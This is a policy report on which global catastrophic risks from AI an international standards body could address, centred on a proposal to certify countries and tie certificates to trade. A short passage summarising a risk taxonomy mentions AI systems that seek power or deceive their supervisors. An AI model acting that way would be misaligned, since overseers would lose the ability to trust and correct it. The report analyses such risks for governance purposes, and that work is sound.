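# Which Global Catastrophic Risks from AI Could an International Standards Body Address?

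## What a standards body does and what counts as a global catastrophe

An international AI standards body would write safety requirements for the most capable AI systems and, in most proposals, check that developers or governments meet them. No such body exists yet, but calls for one are growing. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, reported that on 22 September 2026, 21 countries and the European Union called for international oversight of "frontier" AI, meaning general-purpose models at or near the leading edge of capability. The next day, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, told the UN Security Council that frontier AI needed national and international standards.

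People anywhere can use an AI model that a company built in one country, and an attack or accident involving it can do damage far from where it started. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) concludes that national regulation might therefore fail to manage the risks even inside the country that passes it. This supports some kind of international action, but whether standards are the right kind depends on what a standard can do and how the feared catastrophes would come about.

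### Standards, certificates and accreditation

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) describes a standard as "a formula that describes the best way of doing something". *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024) sorts standards by purpose into those that set a shared vocabulary, those that describe how to run a process, those that cover measurement or product testing, and those that let equipment from different makers work together.

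A standard for fire extinguishers might specify how long an extinguisher must discharge and how much pressure its cylinder must survive. Someone then has to show that a particular extinguisher meets those requirements, a step called conformity assessment. ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), the field's official vocabulary, defines it as "demonstration that specified requirements are fulfilled".

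It matters who demonstrates that a product meets a standard. A manufacturer that tests its own extinguishers is doing a first-party check. An office block owner who tests a sample before buying is doing a second-party check, because the owner has an interest in using the product. A third-party check comes from someone who is independent of the manufacturer and has no such interest. A consultant whom the manufacturer hires and controls still counts as first-party, so an AI developer's announcement that outside experts have examined its model may describe only a first-party check.

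Certification is a third party's formal statement that a product, process, person or organisation meets the requirements. Accreditation is a separate body's confirmation that the certifier is competent and impartial. ISO writes standards but leaves certification to outside bodies. Certificates also have to be maintained. ISO's *Conformity assessment* gives fire extinguishers as an example of products that need regular inspection. A certifier that finds a failure can suspend or withdraw its certificate, but that may be all it can do. Under the ISO/IEC vocabulary, a statement of conformity carries no legal guarantee of its own, so any heavier penalty has to come from a contract or a law.

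### Three kinds of body

ISO and its electrical counterpart, the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), are private organisations whose members are national delegations with equal votes. Industry leads their committees, which work by consensus. Their standards are voluntary, but a legislature can make one binding by citing it in a law. *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* lists several drawbacks of this system for AI. ISO and IEC respond to their members' proposals rather than setting their own agenda. The process is also slow, and committees typically revise a standard only every five years.

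Governments can instead create a body by treaty. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency, sets standards for air travel and audits how well national regulators apply them. Robert Trager and co-authors proposed an International AI Organization (IAIO) in 2023 that would do something similar for AI. Ho and colleagues also take ICAO as a precedent, along with the International Atomic Energy Agency and the Financial Action Task Force, which sets rules against money laundering. The body they propose would set standards and help countries apply them. They leave open whether it should also monitor compliance or control inputs such as computing chips, and they expect it to struggle to attract members and keep its standards current.

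A standards body made up of like-minded governments could move quickly and draw on the technical staff of their AI safety institutes, but countries outside it would have little reason to regard its rules as legitimate. *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* rates ISO and IEC's broad membership high for legitimacy but low for speed and expertise.

An industry can also police itself, as US brokerage firms do through the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA). Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning an AI body modeled on it. Digital Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) traced the idea to Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. According to Stan, the companies hope to launch the body by early 2027, and its rules would cover pre-release tests, incident reports and the certification of external auditors.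 The companies have not said how it could penalize members that break those rules.

They first wanted federal oversight, and fell back on a private plan when a draft White House order failed to win support within the administration. That plan leaves out an important part of the FINRA model. FINRA answers to a government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, and brokers who deal with the public generally have to belong to it. Bill Gates is among those who have said that self-regulation is not enough for AI. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* was more open to the model in July 2026, but said its effectiveness would depend on design choices that were still being made. All three founding companies are American, so the body would become international only if developers elsewhere joined.

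### What AI standards already cover

ISO and IEC run a joint committee on AI, known as SC 42. ISO's catalogue lists about forty published documents from the committee and about fifty more in preparation. They cover topics including terminology, data quality, bias, the robustness of neural networks and environmental sustainability. None of the titles mentions weapons, cyberattacks or catastrophe. The published document closest to these subjects is about the controllability of automated AI systems. Drafts on reporting incidents and on red teaming (attacking a system on purpose to find its weaknesses) are at an early stage.

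The best-known document in the catalogue is ISO/IEC 42001, which dates from December 2023 and offers companies a route to certification. It describes a management system, meaning the policies, responsibilities and regular reviews an organisation uses to keep track of its AI, and it contains thirty-eight controls under nine objectives. *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* (2026) points out that the standard governs the organisation's processes, while context, contract or law determines which risks are unacceptable. An auditor can therefore confirm that a developer has a procedure for assessing risk, but the standard contains no criteria for judging whether the developer should release a model that could help someone make a pathogen.

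Part of the trouble is that ISO defines "risk" as "effect of uncertainty on objectives", meaning the organisation's own objectives. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) argues that ISO/IEC 42001 therefore manages risk to the organisation, while the EU's AI Act requires companies to manage risk to people outside it. European standards writers are drafting a separate document to meet the Act's requirements. ISO/IEC 42005, a newer text on impact assessment, comes closer to those requirements because it covers effects on individuals and society.

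The other part is timing, because ISO and IEC's main risk standards for AI largely predate general-purpose models, as Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) note in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*. Safety engineers normally begin by writing down what a system is for, which works for a program that reads X-rays but works badly for a model that will answer almost any request. The people assessing such a model also have to consider uses that nobody intended, and methods for anticipating misuse are still immature.

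Ziosi and colleagues distinguish problems where scientists have not reached agreement, problems where frontier AI practice conflicts with established risk management, and problems where everyone agrees what to do but companies do it badly. Certification is well suited to correcting poor implementation, but it can do little where scientists have yet to agree, because a committee has no settled answer to write into a standard.

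Work to fill the gap has begun. *Help Shape Standards for Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), from the American National Standards Institute (ANSI), announced a US project on the distinctive risks of frontier models, such as advanced cyber and biological threats. Enterprise Singapore's *Singapore champions new global AI testing standardisation efforts* (2026) described a proposed ISO/IEC standard for testing generative AI, the first of its kind. It was still a proposal in April 2026.

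### What counts as a catastrophe

Bostrom and Cirkovic (2008), in *Global Catastrophic Risks*, use the term "global catastrophic risk" for a risk "with the potential to wreak death and destruction on a global scale". An event that killed 10 million people or did $10 trillion of damage would count, even if some regions escaped unharmed, but one that killed 10,000 people or did $10 billion of damage, such as a major earthquake, would not. They set no exact threshold between those figures.

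Nick Bostrom, a philosopher and one of that book's two editors, later set a much higher threshold in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), where he considered what sort of disaster would justify drastic changes to policing and world government. The disaster would have to be at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in global economic output lasting over a decade. Fifteen per cent of today's population is about 1.2 billion people, more than a hundred times the figure in the earlier book. COVID-19 passed the lower threshold on most estimates of excess deaths but fell far short of the higher one.

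An existential catastrophe is human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of what humanity could have become. A dictatorship that nobody could ever overthrow would count even if everyone survived. The following sections mostly cover risks of less severe global catastrophes, though several of these risks could in principle become existential.

### How AI might cause one

The most widely used classification of the dangers comes from the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) sorts them by cause.

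Hendrycks and colleagues start with malicious use, and with Aum Shinrikyo, a cult whose members wanted to bring about the end of the world. In 1995 the cult released nerve gas on the Tokyo subway, killing 13 people and seriously injuring 5,800. The worry is that AI could help such a group do more harm. They cite an estimate that about 30,000 people have the training and access to create new pathogens, and argue that AI assistants could greatly increase that number, and with it the risk. This argument depends on the assumption that most would-be attackers are held back by a lack of knowledge rather than a lack of materials or practical skill.

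Their second source of risk is the race between companies and between states. Competitors may release unsafe systems or hand decisions over to machines, even though none of them wants the outcome. If armed forces automate their responses, a skirmish could escalate before any human has time to step in.

Organisational failure can happen without malice or competition, as it did at Chernobyl and in the loss of the space shuttle Challenger. Examples in AI include a dangerous model being leaked or stolen, and a company ignoring its own staff's warnings. The last source of risk is the AI itself, which might pursue a flawed version of the goal its developers intended, acquire power because power is useful for almost any goal, or deceive the people supervising it.

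Certifiers are familiar with only some of the measures Hendrycks and colleagues recommend. Against organisational failure, they recommend external audits, layered defences and information security, which auditors in other industries already check. Against rogue AI, they mostly recommend research. They also conceded in 2023 that AI systems were not yet advanced enough to contribute to every risk on their list.

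Fixing one danger does not fix the rest. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) makes this point about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broadly human-level abilities or better. An AGI that did exactly what its owners wanted could still help a small group dominate the world. And if governments merely believed that AGI would give its owner a decisive advantage, they would have a reason to go to war to stop a rival from getting it.

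Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most are white (beneficial) and some are grey (mixed). A black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. "By default" means in a world like the present one, where states cannot reliably stop every small group from breaking the law, states have no reliable way to resolve conflicts over vital interests, and human motives vary widely. A few people would destroy civilisation even if doing so caused them great harm, and Bostrom calls them the "apocalyptic residual".

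He then separates vulnerabilities by who does the damage and why.

In a Type-1 vulnerability, almost anyone can cause mass destruction. Bostrom's example is a world in which building a nuclear bomb takes only some glass, some metal and a battery. If a hundred thousand people could build one and one in ten thousand of them wanted to, ten people would be both able and willing. The more destructive a weapon is, the harder it can be to make and still create a Type-1 vulnerability. If a semi-skilled team of five needed a year to build one small nuclear device, most cities would probably survive. If the same team could spend that year making a pathogen that kills billions from a single release, Bostrom thinks civilisation would probably fall within a few years.

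Type-2a concerns powerful actors with a reason to do harm, such as two nuclear states that would each survive a war only by striking first. Type-2b concerns very large numbers of ordinary actors who each do a little damage, as in a much worse version of global warming. Type-0 concerns bad luck, where a technology carries a hidden danger and even well-coordinated people go ahead because they have misjudged it. For example, physicists expected the Castle Bravo nuclear test of 1954 to yield 6 megatons, but it yielded 15 because they had wrongly assumed that one of the two lithium isotopes in the bomb would not contribute.

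Each type poses a different problem for a standards body. Apocalyptic terrorists will not comply with a standard, so a Type-1 standard has to bind whoever supplies the tools. For example, Bostrom suggests leaving DNA synthesis to a small number of closely monitored providers. With Type-2a, the states that would have to sign also have a motive to cheat. With Type-0, the experts who write the standard may well overlook the same danger as the people running the experiment.

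Bostrom leaves open whether a black ball exists, but thinks it unreasonable to be confident that none does. The economist Robin Hanson (2018), in *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, doubted that technology is trending towards easy mass destruction and warned about the downsides of relying too heavily on governance. His warning applies more strongly to worldwide surveillance, which Bostrom thinks full protection against Type-1 dangers would require, than to a body that certifies AI developers. On Bostrom's view, though, such a body would provide only partial protection against those dangers.

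### How many have to cooperate

A global public good, such as clean air or the absence of smallpox, benefits every country once it exists, and one country's benefit takes nothing from another's. In *Why cooperate?* (2007), the economist Scott Barrett classified these goods by how many countries have to contribute, a question that any international body faces.

Some global public goods need only one country to provide them. If a single country can deflect an asteroid, everybody is safe. Other goods depend on the weakest link. Polio is gone only when it is gone everywhere, so one failed state can undo the work of all the others. Limiting climate change depends on the total emissions of all countries. A treaty that covers the large emitters can achieve most of the necessary cuts without Monaco, whose emissions make no real difference to the climate.

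AI safety has elements of each. A method for detecting AI-designed pathogens would be a single-best-effort good if its inventors shared it. Preventing harms that add up from many careless products depends on total effort, so every company that improves helps a little. Hendrycks and colleagues describe a weakest-link case in which one research group publishes an AI system with biological skills because it alone believes the benefits outweigh the risks. If that group is wrong, the other groups' caution does not prevent the harm.

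Barrett also compared two environmental treaties to examine what makes countries take part. Once enough countries had joined the Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, it imposed trade sanctions on those that stayed out. Staying out became more expensive as membership grew. The Kyoto Protocol on climate change bound only 38 wealthy countries, which left more than 150 others free to continue as before.

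Anomaly (2009), in a review of *Why Cooperate?*, thinks that trade sanctions do not fully explain the Montreal Protocol's success. Cheap substitutes existed for the chemicals that damage the ozone layer but not for fossil fuels, so the protocol required much less of countries than a climate treaty would. The same objection applies to AI, because a penalty that would persuade a developer to run some extra tests might not persuade it, or its government, to give up a lead.

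Barrett (2016), in *Coordination vs. Voluntarism and Enforcement in Sustaining International Environmental Cooperation*, found that states coordinate fairly easily but struggle to enforce agreements against their own interests. Many technical standards require only coordination. Once most countries use one size of shipping container, for example, the rest want to use it too. A safety standard that slows a developer down requires enforcement, unless something else, such as access to a large market, makes compliance worthwhile. Much of the disagreement between supporters and sceptics of an AI standards body is about whether anything could turn this enforcement problem into a coordination problem.

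### Five questions for each risk

The sections below apply the same five questions to each risk. The questions are based on the ideas above and were written for this report, so they are not an established scale.

1. Who must act? The answer could be a handful of companies, thousands of suppliers, a government or somebody in hiding. A standard has to bind the party that can prevent the harm, who is often not the party that intends it.
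2. Can the requirement be measured? An assessor needs something definite to check. "The model must be safe" will not do, and where scientists disagree about what to test, a committee cannot settle the matter by voting.
3. Can compliance be verified? Someone independent must be able to get access and see whether the claim is true. A requirement can be perfectly measurable inside a laboratory that no inspector may enter.
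4. Does breach cost anything? Losing a certificate hurts only if customers, insurers, regulators or trading partners care about it, and it has to hurt more than the breach pays.
5. How many must comply? For some risks each additional participant helps. For others a single holdout is enough to cause the catastrophe.

Standards work well for fire extinguishers. The manufacturer is the one who must comply, a laboratory can time the discharge, an independent inspector can visit the factory, and builders will not buy a model that fire codes prohibit. Partial coverage also works, because an extinguisher protects its own building regardless of what the neighbours have done.

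From here on, a standard *reaches* a risk if people can write it, check it and enforce it on enough of the right parties to lower the risk materially. It need not eliminate the risk, and a very bad answer to just one of the five questions can make it fail.

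## The proposal to certify countries for AI safety

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes certifying governments instead of companies and tying the certificate to trade, so that losing it would be costly. Under the plan, the International AI Organization (IAIO) would check whether each country regulates its AI developers adequately. Countries that passed would stop buying AI products from countries that failed, and might also stop selling them AI chips.

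### How certification would work

Governments would first agree on minimum standards. Their laws would not have to match, and any country could set stricter rules. Each country's regulator would then apply the standards to companies in its territory.

Trager and colleagues sketch a licensing system that regulators could use to do this. A developer would need a licence for any model whose training used more than a set amount of computation, for example 10^24 arithmetic operations. Before training began, it would tell the regulator what data and hardware it planned to use, and either the developer or an outside assessor would evaluate the risks. The company itself would also need a licence, which would depend on its security and its record of following the rules. Any data centre with more than about 1,000 specialised chips would need one too. Data centres would have to account for the chips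 they bought and could not rent computing power to unlicensed developers, so a company that ignored the regulator would struggle to find anywhere to train its model.

The IAIO would then audit the regulators, checking whether each country had written the standards into law and whether its regulator could enforce them. Hiring people who can evaluate advanced AI models takes much longer than copying another country's law. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) already audits countries' money-laundering controls in this way, assessing both whether the right laws exist and whether the countries' systems achieve 11 defined outcomes.

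Many small countries could not afford a specialist AI regulator. If they asked, the IAIO would monitor their companies, but each country's own courts and officials would still impose any penalties. People might also trust an outside inspector more. Hans Blix, a former head of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), once said that a sign saying the building's owner had inspected the lift would not reassure many passengers.

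Trager and colleagues call the last step conditional market access. Certified countries would ban imports of goods that contain any AI supplied by uncertified countries. They could also refuse to export AI chips and other inputs to uncertified countries. A certificate would not guarantee a supply of chips, because exporting governments also restrict sales for geopolitical reasons.

All this assumes that the leading AI countries have regulators for the IAIO to audit. The United States, where OpenAI, Google and Anthropic are based, has been slow to create a federal system of this kind. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) lists two federal proposals for twice-yearly audits of frontier AI that would cover catastrophic risks. One was a discussion draft from June 2026, and a member of Congress introduced the other in July. Neither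 is in force. California enacted a law on AI auditors in September, but it mainly sets up a register, which auditors have until 2029 to join.

### Making enforcement a condition of certification

Trade penalties are known to be hard to sustain. Every member of the IAIO would benefit if the others shut out uncertified countries, but each would be tempted to keep buying cheap AI services from those countries. If enough members did so, the penalty would disappear.

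*International governance of civilian AI via jurisdictional certification* (Harack, 2024) describes a basic and a strong version of the plan. In the basic version, each country decides whether to restrict trade with uncertified countries. The strong version requires a country to write those restrictions into law before it can be certified.

The strong version makes it harder for a reluctant government to avoid enforcing the rules. Suppose a certified country's hospitals want to buy diagnostic software from an uncertified one. Under the basic version, the government can allow the purchase by doing nothing. Under the strong version, its own law prohibits the purchase, and repealing that law would put at risk its certificate and its access to every other member's market. Avoiding enforcement would therefore require several governments to act together, as enforcement itself normally does.

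There is some evidence that such penalties help. Trager and colleagues cite a 2022 review by Steven Hoffman and co-authors, which found that most international treaties had not produced their intended effects. Treaties with enforcement provisions linked to trade or finance were the most likely to succeed. Some maritime rules also require countries to put enforcement into domestic law, and Trager and colleagues think this has worked well.

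The strong version is harder to launch because the founding countries would have to commit to bans before they knew which countries the bans would affect. It could also unravel if a very large market left, because the remaining members would be legally bound to stop buying that market's AI, and some might prefer to leave as well. Trager and colleagues accept that the departure of only a few key markets could reduce the strong version to the basic one or end the agreement.

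### Why the plan covers civilian AI and starts with public safety

The plan excludes AI that a state builds under its direct authority for sensitive purposes such as defence or intelligence. This omission is large because armed forces control most of the world's most dangerous capabilities. Trager and colleagues would like governments to work on military AI in parallel, but do not want civilian rules to wait for arms control, which is slow and often fails.

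They also expected the serious risks to appear first in the private sector. In 2022, US companies invested about $47 billion in AI and the US government about $3 billion. Civilian rules might also have some effect on armed forces, which buy from many of the same suppliers and could later adopt inspection methods that civilian regulators have tested.

The proposal starts with public safety because countries are more likely to agree on it. The EU, the United States and China have different ideas about privacy, and the members of an IAIO that began with that subject would probably spend years arguing. No government wants somebody to use a chatbot to help make a biological weapon. The five permanent members of the UN Security Council also share an interest in stopping smaller actors from gaining the means to threaten them. Most of these dangers come from the most capable general-purpose models,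 so the first standards would apply to relatively few developers. Countries could later extend the system to bias or other subjects if they came to agree on them.

Governments that share an interest in avoiding disaster may not agree on how to avoid it. For example, they could all oppose AI-assisted terrorism and still disagree about which tests a model must pass, how much delay is acceptable and who should see the results.

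### Aviation, shipping and money laundering

Trager and colleagues modelled the IAIO on three international bodies that audit governments and leave penalties to others. These bodies have operated long enough to give some idea of whether the approach works.

In aviation, ICAO publishes the results of its audits of national regulators but leaves it to national authorities to ground planes. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) runs its own assessments of foreign regulators against ICAO standards. The FAA's *International Aviation Safety Assessment (IASA) Program* lists the eight areas these assessments cover, including whether the country has the necessary laws, properly trained inspectors and a process for following up on safety problems. The FAA rates a country Category 1 if it meets the standards and Category 2 if it does not.

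The usual US penalty for a failing country is milder than the ban on its airlines that Trager and colleagues describe. When the FAA moved Mexico down to Category 2, Mexican airlines could keep their existing flights to the United States but could not add new ones, according to the FAA's *Federal Aviation Administration Announces Results of Mexico's Safety Assessment*. US airlines also had to stop selling seats on Mexican-operated flights under their own names. The FAA blocked new services from Costa Rica in the same way. The FAA's *International Aviation Safety Assessment (IASA) Program* (2025) shows both countries back in Category 1 by April 2025, with Bangladesh and a group of Eastern Caribbean states in Category 2.

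In the first round of assessments, two-thirds of foreign regulators had deficiencies. By 2022, 90 per cent of the rated countries met the standards, according to the FAA's *Changes to the International Aviation Safety Assessment (IASA) Program* (2022), which treats the change as evidence that the programme works. But some of the improvement may come from changes in which countries are rated. The FAA assesses a new country only after one of its airlines applies to serve the US market, and it removes countries that have had no relevant activity for two years (four until 2022). A country that gave up on flying to the United States would eventually drop out of the figures instead of counting as a failure.

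Trager and colleagues also point out that the world had 41 civil aviation accidents in 1944, the year ICAO was founded, and 23 in 2019, even though passenger numbers had grown many thousandfold. Planes, navigation and weather forecasting all improved over those 75 years, so it is hard to say how much of the decline is due to ICAO.

Shipping works in a similar way. The International Maritime Organization (IMO) audits member states, and port authorities can respond by detaining or turning away ships from a country that has fallen below the standards. Even a ship from a compliant country may face extra inspections and delays if it has called at a non-compliant country's ports. Trager and colleagues don't report how much port controls have improved safety, so the shipping example is mostly evidence that governments are willing to run such a system.

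Money laundering is the precedent with the best data. FATF puts countries with weak controls on a public "grey list" while they work to fix the problems. The list does not prohibit any transaction, but banks and investors may pull back because dealing with a listed country means more paperwork and risk. In an International Monetary Fund working paper, *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows*, Kida and Paetzold (2021) used data on 89 mostly emerging and developing economies from 2000 to 2017 and estimated that grey-listing reduced capital inflows by an average of 7.6 per cent of GDP. Direct investment, purchases of shares and bonds, and bank lending and other flows each fell by roughly 3 per cent of GDP or a little more.

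That is a very large effect, and other researchers have found smaller ones. Kida and Paetzold review five earlier studies, whose results range from little systematic effect on bank flows to a fall of about 15 per cent in bank inflows. In *Do Warnings Change Behavior?*, Lagarda and Verastegui (2026) tried to measure the effect of the formal announcement alone, excluding the damage done while investors are expecting bad news. They found that inflows fell by 1.3 to 2.6 per cent of quarterly GDP. For a country that produces $100 billion a year, that would be about $325 million to $650 million in a quarter, compared with about $1.9 billion under Kida and Paetzold's estimate, which also uses quarterly GDP. The lower figures are probably a safer guide to what a public listing adds by itself, though a country that wants to avoid being listed cares about the total effect, including the damage done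 before the announcement.

Countries do seem to respond to the pressure. Trager and colleagues report that the share of countries complying with FATF's recommendations rose from 36 per cent in 2012 to 76 per cent in 2022. Nobody knows whether this has reduced money laundering, and Lagarda and Verastegui say that their findings are about pressure on countries, not crime. Similarly, an IAIO might persuade a hundred governments to adopt its standards without making a catastrophe any less likely, if the standards required the wrong things.

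### What would happen to a country that failed

Trager and colleagues do not set out a full procedure for dealing with a country that fails to meet the standards, but one could be adapted from the FAA's.

Norland, a hypothetical mid-sized country, has passed an AI law that meets the international standards, but its regulator has six employees and has never refused a licence. Norland's largest developer trains a model well above the computation threshold without filing any of the required information, and the regulator learns about it from a newspaper.

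IAIO staff might first raise the matter privately, as the FAA often does. If Norland did nothing, they would announce a formal reassessment, during which certified countries would hold their AI trade with Norland at its current level. The FAA introduced a similar freeze in 2022, partly to resist outside pressure to delay its decisions. IAIO auditors would then examine Norland's laws, staffing and past decisions, give the government a list of failings and let it show what it had done to correct them.

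Suppose that Norland still failed. Companies in certified countries could no longer buy its developer's products, and if members had adopted export controls, its data centres could not buy new chips from those companies either. Norland would get a corrective plan with deadlines. The quickest solution might be to let the IAIO monitor its developers directly while Norland hired and trained more staff. Norland could then ask for a new assessment.

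Regaining the certificate might not repair all the damage. Lagarda and Verastegui found that financial flows recovered by only 40 to 70 per cent after countries left the grey list, possibly because banks that had cut their ties were slow to rebuild them. Foreign customers who had switched to another AI supplier might also be slow to return to Norland's. The risk of lasting damage makes the threat of losing the certificate a stronger deterrent, but it also reduces the reward for reform once a country has lost it.

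Timing is a more serious problem. Aviation regulators can stop an unsafe airline from making its next flight. But in Norland, the developer had trained its model before any auditor arrived, and if someone had copied or released the model, a trade ban could not have undone that. The threat of exclusion therefore has to persuade Norland's government to supervise its developers before one of them does something irreversible.

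### Whether the trade penalty would work

Identifying a plane's airline is much easier than finding out which AI systems helped to make a product. Trager and colleagues want import rules to cover any AI used in a product's development. Taken literally, that could include a car whose engineers used an uncertified model to write a small part of its braking software. A customs officer could not tell this by inspecting the finished car.

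Other industries have tackled similar problems with chain-of-custody audits, in which inspectors follow a product through each company that handles it. These audits let buyers know that a plank came from a sustainably managed forest, even though it looks like any other plank. Trager and colleagues note that comparable methods are being developed for digital goods, but admit that the controls on software would need further work. A narrower rule would be easier to enforce. Customs and trade officials could start with AI models and services that companies sell openly under their own names, and leave the car's braking software for later. Rules on chips would be easier still to enforce, because chips are physical objects and only one party can have a given chip at a time.

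Countries that lost business might challenge the restrictions under international trade law, but Trager and colleagues think the restrictions would probably survive. World Trade Organization rules allow governments to restrict trade to protect life, health or essential security, as long as they do not use safety as an excuse for protectionism. The rules on technical barriers to trade also favour measures based on international standards, which the IAIO would supply. A dispute panel could still ask whether the ban contributed to safety and whether a less restrictive measure would have been enough. This is another argument for the narrower rule, since a government would struggle to defend a ban that its own officials could not apply.

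The biggest doubt is whether exclusion would worry the countries that matter most. Kida and Paetzold left China out of their sample because of its size and other unusual features, and the United States was not in it. Lagarda and Verastegui found that the damage from grey-listing was concentrated in emerging and developing economies and in countries especially open to trade and foreign capital. This evidence is about countries that depend on foreign money. A country with a large home market, its own leading developers and its own chip supply would have much less to fear. The other members would also harm themselves if they cut off the best AI models.

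Trager and colleagues reply that leading states want access to global markets and do not want to be undercut by countries with lax rules. One major accident could also frighten investors and the public everywhere, as nuclear accidents did. Trager and colleagues would also offer leading states influence, for instance by reserving seats on the IAIO's board for the countries with the most advanced AI industries, as the IAEA does for nuclear technology. These are good reasons to join for a leading state that already takes the risks seriously, but they may not be enough for a government that sees AI as a race it has to win. The trade penalty is therefore better suited to spreading rules from the leading states to other countries than to imposing rules on the leaders.

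### Secrets, and what auditors would not see

Some countries might use an international inspectorate to learn how their rivals build AI. Trager and colleagues note that less advanced states are believed to have used the IAEA to discover technological secrets. Fear of such spying can also prevent an agreement from having any inspections. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) reports that the United States rejected a proposed method of verifying the Biological Weapons Convention because it might expose proprietary information. The convention still has no formal inspections, and the Soviet Union ran a secret weapons programme while a member.

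To protect secrets, the IAIO would keep its auditors out of the most advanced laboratories. American and Chinese officials would each inspect their own country's developers, and the IAIO would assess only the officials. Secrets could still leak through the standards themselves. Suppose one developer discovered how to train a model with a tenth of the usual computation. The people who set the computation threshold would need to know this was possible, but telling them might alert competitors.

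Trager and colleagues suggest that the IAIO could handle this information as the IAEA handles national intelligence. The IAEA shares such intelligence only with a few staff members who have signed confidentiality agreements, and governments can brief its director general in private. A government could also recommend a stricter standard without explaining why. Trager and colleagues expect these measures to help but not to fully solve the problem.

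Relying on national regulators creates a different weakness. If a government wanted to protect its most successful AI company, its regulator could overlook a dangerous model and send the IAIO records that appeared to be in order. An international auditor who never entered the laboratory might not notice. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes an agency that would monitor companies and large computing clusters directly, and could perhaps send its own inspectors. This agency would be harder to deceive, but would give states more reason to worry about their secrets. Trager and colleagues chose the arrangement that governments were more likely to accept.

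### One body or several

Governments might not have to give all this work to one organisation. Ho and colleagues divide the possible tasks among four kinds of institution.

| Institution | What it would do | Existing bodies like it |
|---|---|---|
| Commission on Frontier AI | Build scientific agreement about AI's opportunities and risks | Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change |
| Advanced AI Governance Organization | Set safety standards, help countries apply them and possibly monitor compliance | ICAO, IAEA, FATF |
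| Frontier AI Collaborative | Give more of the world access to advanced AI | Gavi (the vaccine alliance), the Global Fund |
| AI Safety Project | Give leading researchers the models and computing power for safety research | CERN (particle physics), ITER (nuclear fusion) |

The IAIO is a version of the Advanced AI Governance Organization that adds a trade penalty to persuade countries to take part. The other institutions could help it. A commission could establish which dangers scientists agree on, giving the standards committee a basis for its standards. Safety researchers could develop better tests, although Ho and colleagues warn that a separate project might struggle to get access to the best models and could take researchers away from the companies building those models. A collaborative that shared useful AI would give poorer countries a reason to join besides the fear of losing trade.

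A single organisation that did everything would be simpler to deal with, but one political dispute could hold up all its work. *International Governance of Civilian AI* leaves the IAIO's form open. It could belong to the UN, or be an independent non-profit or a partnership between governments and private organisations, and it would not necessarily need a treaty. The authors were not sure that it should belong to the UN, because the great powers disagree about AI more than about aviation or the spread of nuclear weapons.

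Membership involves a similar choice, between a small club of friendly countries and a body open to all. Members of a small club would be more willing to trust one another with sensitive information, but outsiders might not accept the club's standards. Trager, Kreps and Harack, in *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI*, a summary of the plan, suggest that a few major players could begin and let the trade restrictions draw in others. The two approaches can also be combined, with basic standards for everyone and stricter ones within the club. But if the club left out a leading AI country, its penalties would be weak from the start.

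### Keeping up with the technology

Governments can create an international organisation quickly when they want to. In 1944, it took 52 governments little more than a month to negotiate the agreement that founded ICAO. Trager and colleagues hoped that a summit could lead to agreement on the IAIO's structure within six months, but more than three years later nobody has founded it.

Writing the standards and keeping them current may be the harder job. AI changes much faster than the five-year cycle on which ISO and IEC typically revise their standards. METR, an independent organisation, measures the time horizon of AI models, which is the length of task a model can complete half the time, based on how long the task would take a skilled person. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) estimated in November that time horizons on METR's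 largely software-based tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months. The best public models had reached up to 27 hours, compared with about an hour in March 2025.

At that rate, the time horizon grows about tenfold in a year. If the trend somehow lasted for the five years between two revisions of a standard, the time horizon would double nearly 17 times, growing about a hundred-thousandfold. The older trend, from 2019 to 2025, was slower. METR (2026) estimated that the time horizon doubled about every seven months in that period, which would still mean nearly four-hundredfold growth in five years.

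*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) argues that these measurements are misleading. It compares extrapolations from METR's work with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. For tasks that models complete successfully 80 per cent of the time, the extrapolated length was 33 times what OpenAI's data showed and 41 times what Google's showed. If the gap stayed at 33 times, abilities in real work would trail the benchmarks by about a year and a half at the current rate of doubling, which would not help a committee on a five-year schedule very much. But Naam also argues that the gap is widening, which would mean that abilities in real work are growing more slowly than METR's trend suggests. Standards writers would then have more time than the benchmarks imply, but probably not five years.

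How quickly a standard goes out of date depends on what it measures. Ho and colleagues cite estimates that the computing cost of training a model to a given level of performance falls about tenfold every two years. If better algorithms accounted for all of that fall, a model that needed 10^24 operations this year would need only 10^23 two years from now. It would then fall below the 10^24 threshold, and its developer would no longer need a licence for it. A threshold based on what a model can do would not have this problem. For example, the standard could require stricter security for any model able to carry out a particular kind of cyberattack, however little computation its developer had used. Assessors would still need a test that could detect the ability, and would have to replace the test as models improved.

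Trager and colleagues propose that the IAIO's technical staff update such details regularly and that national regulators put the changes into effect without a new round of diplomacy. ICAO's technical panels already draw on industry expertise. An IAIO would have to do the same, because AI companies employ most of the people who understand frontier models, and it would need a way to stop those companies from writing the rules to suit themselves. The Forest Stewardship Council, which certifies timber, deals with this problem by giving environmental, social and economic interests equal voting power in its general assembly.

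## Biological weapons: safeguards on models that companies host

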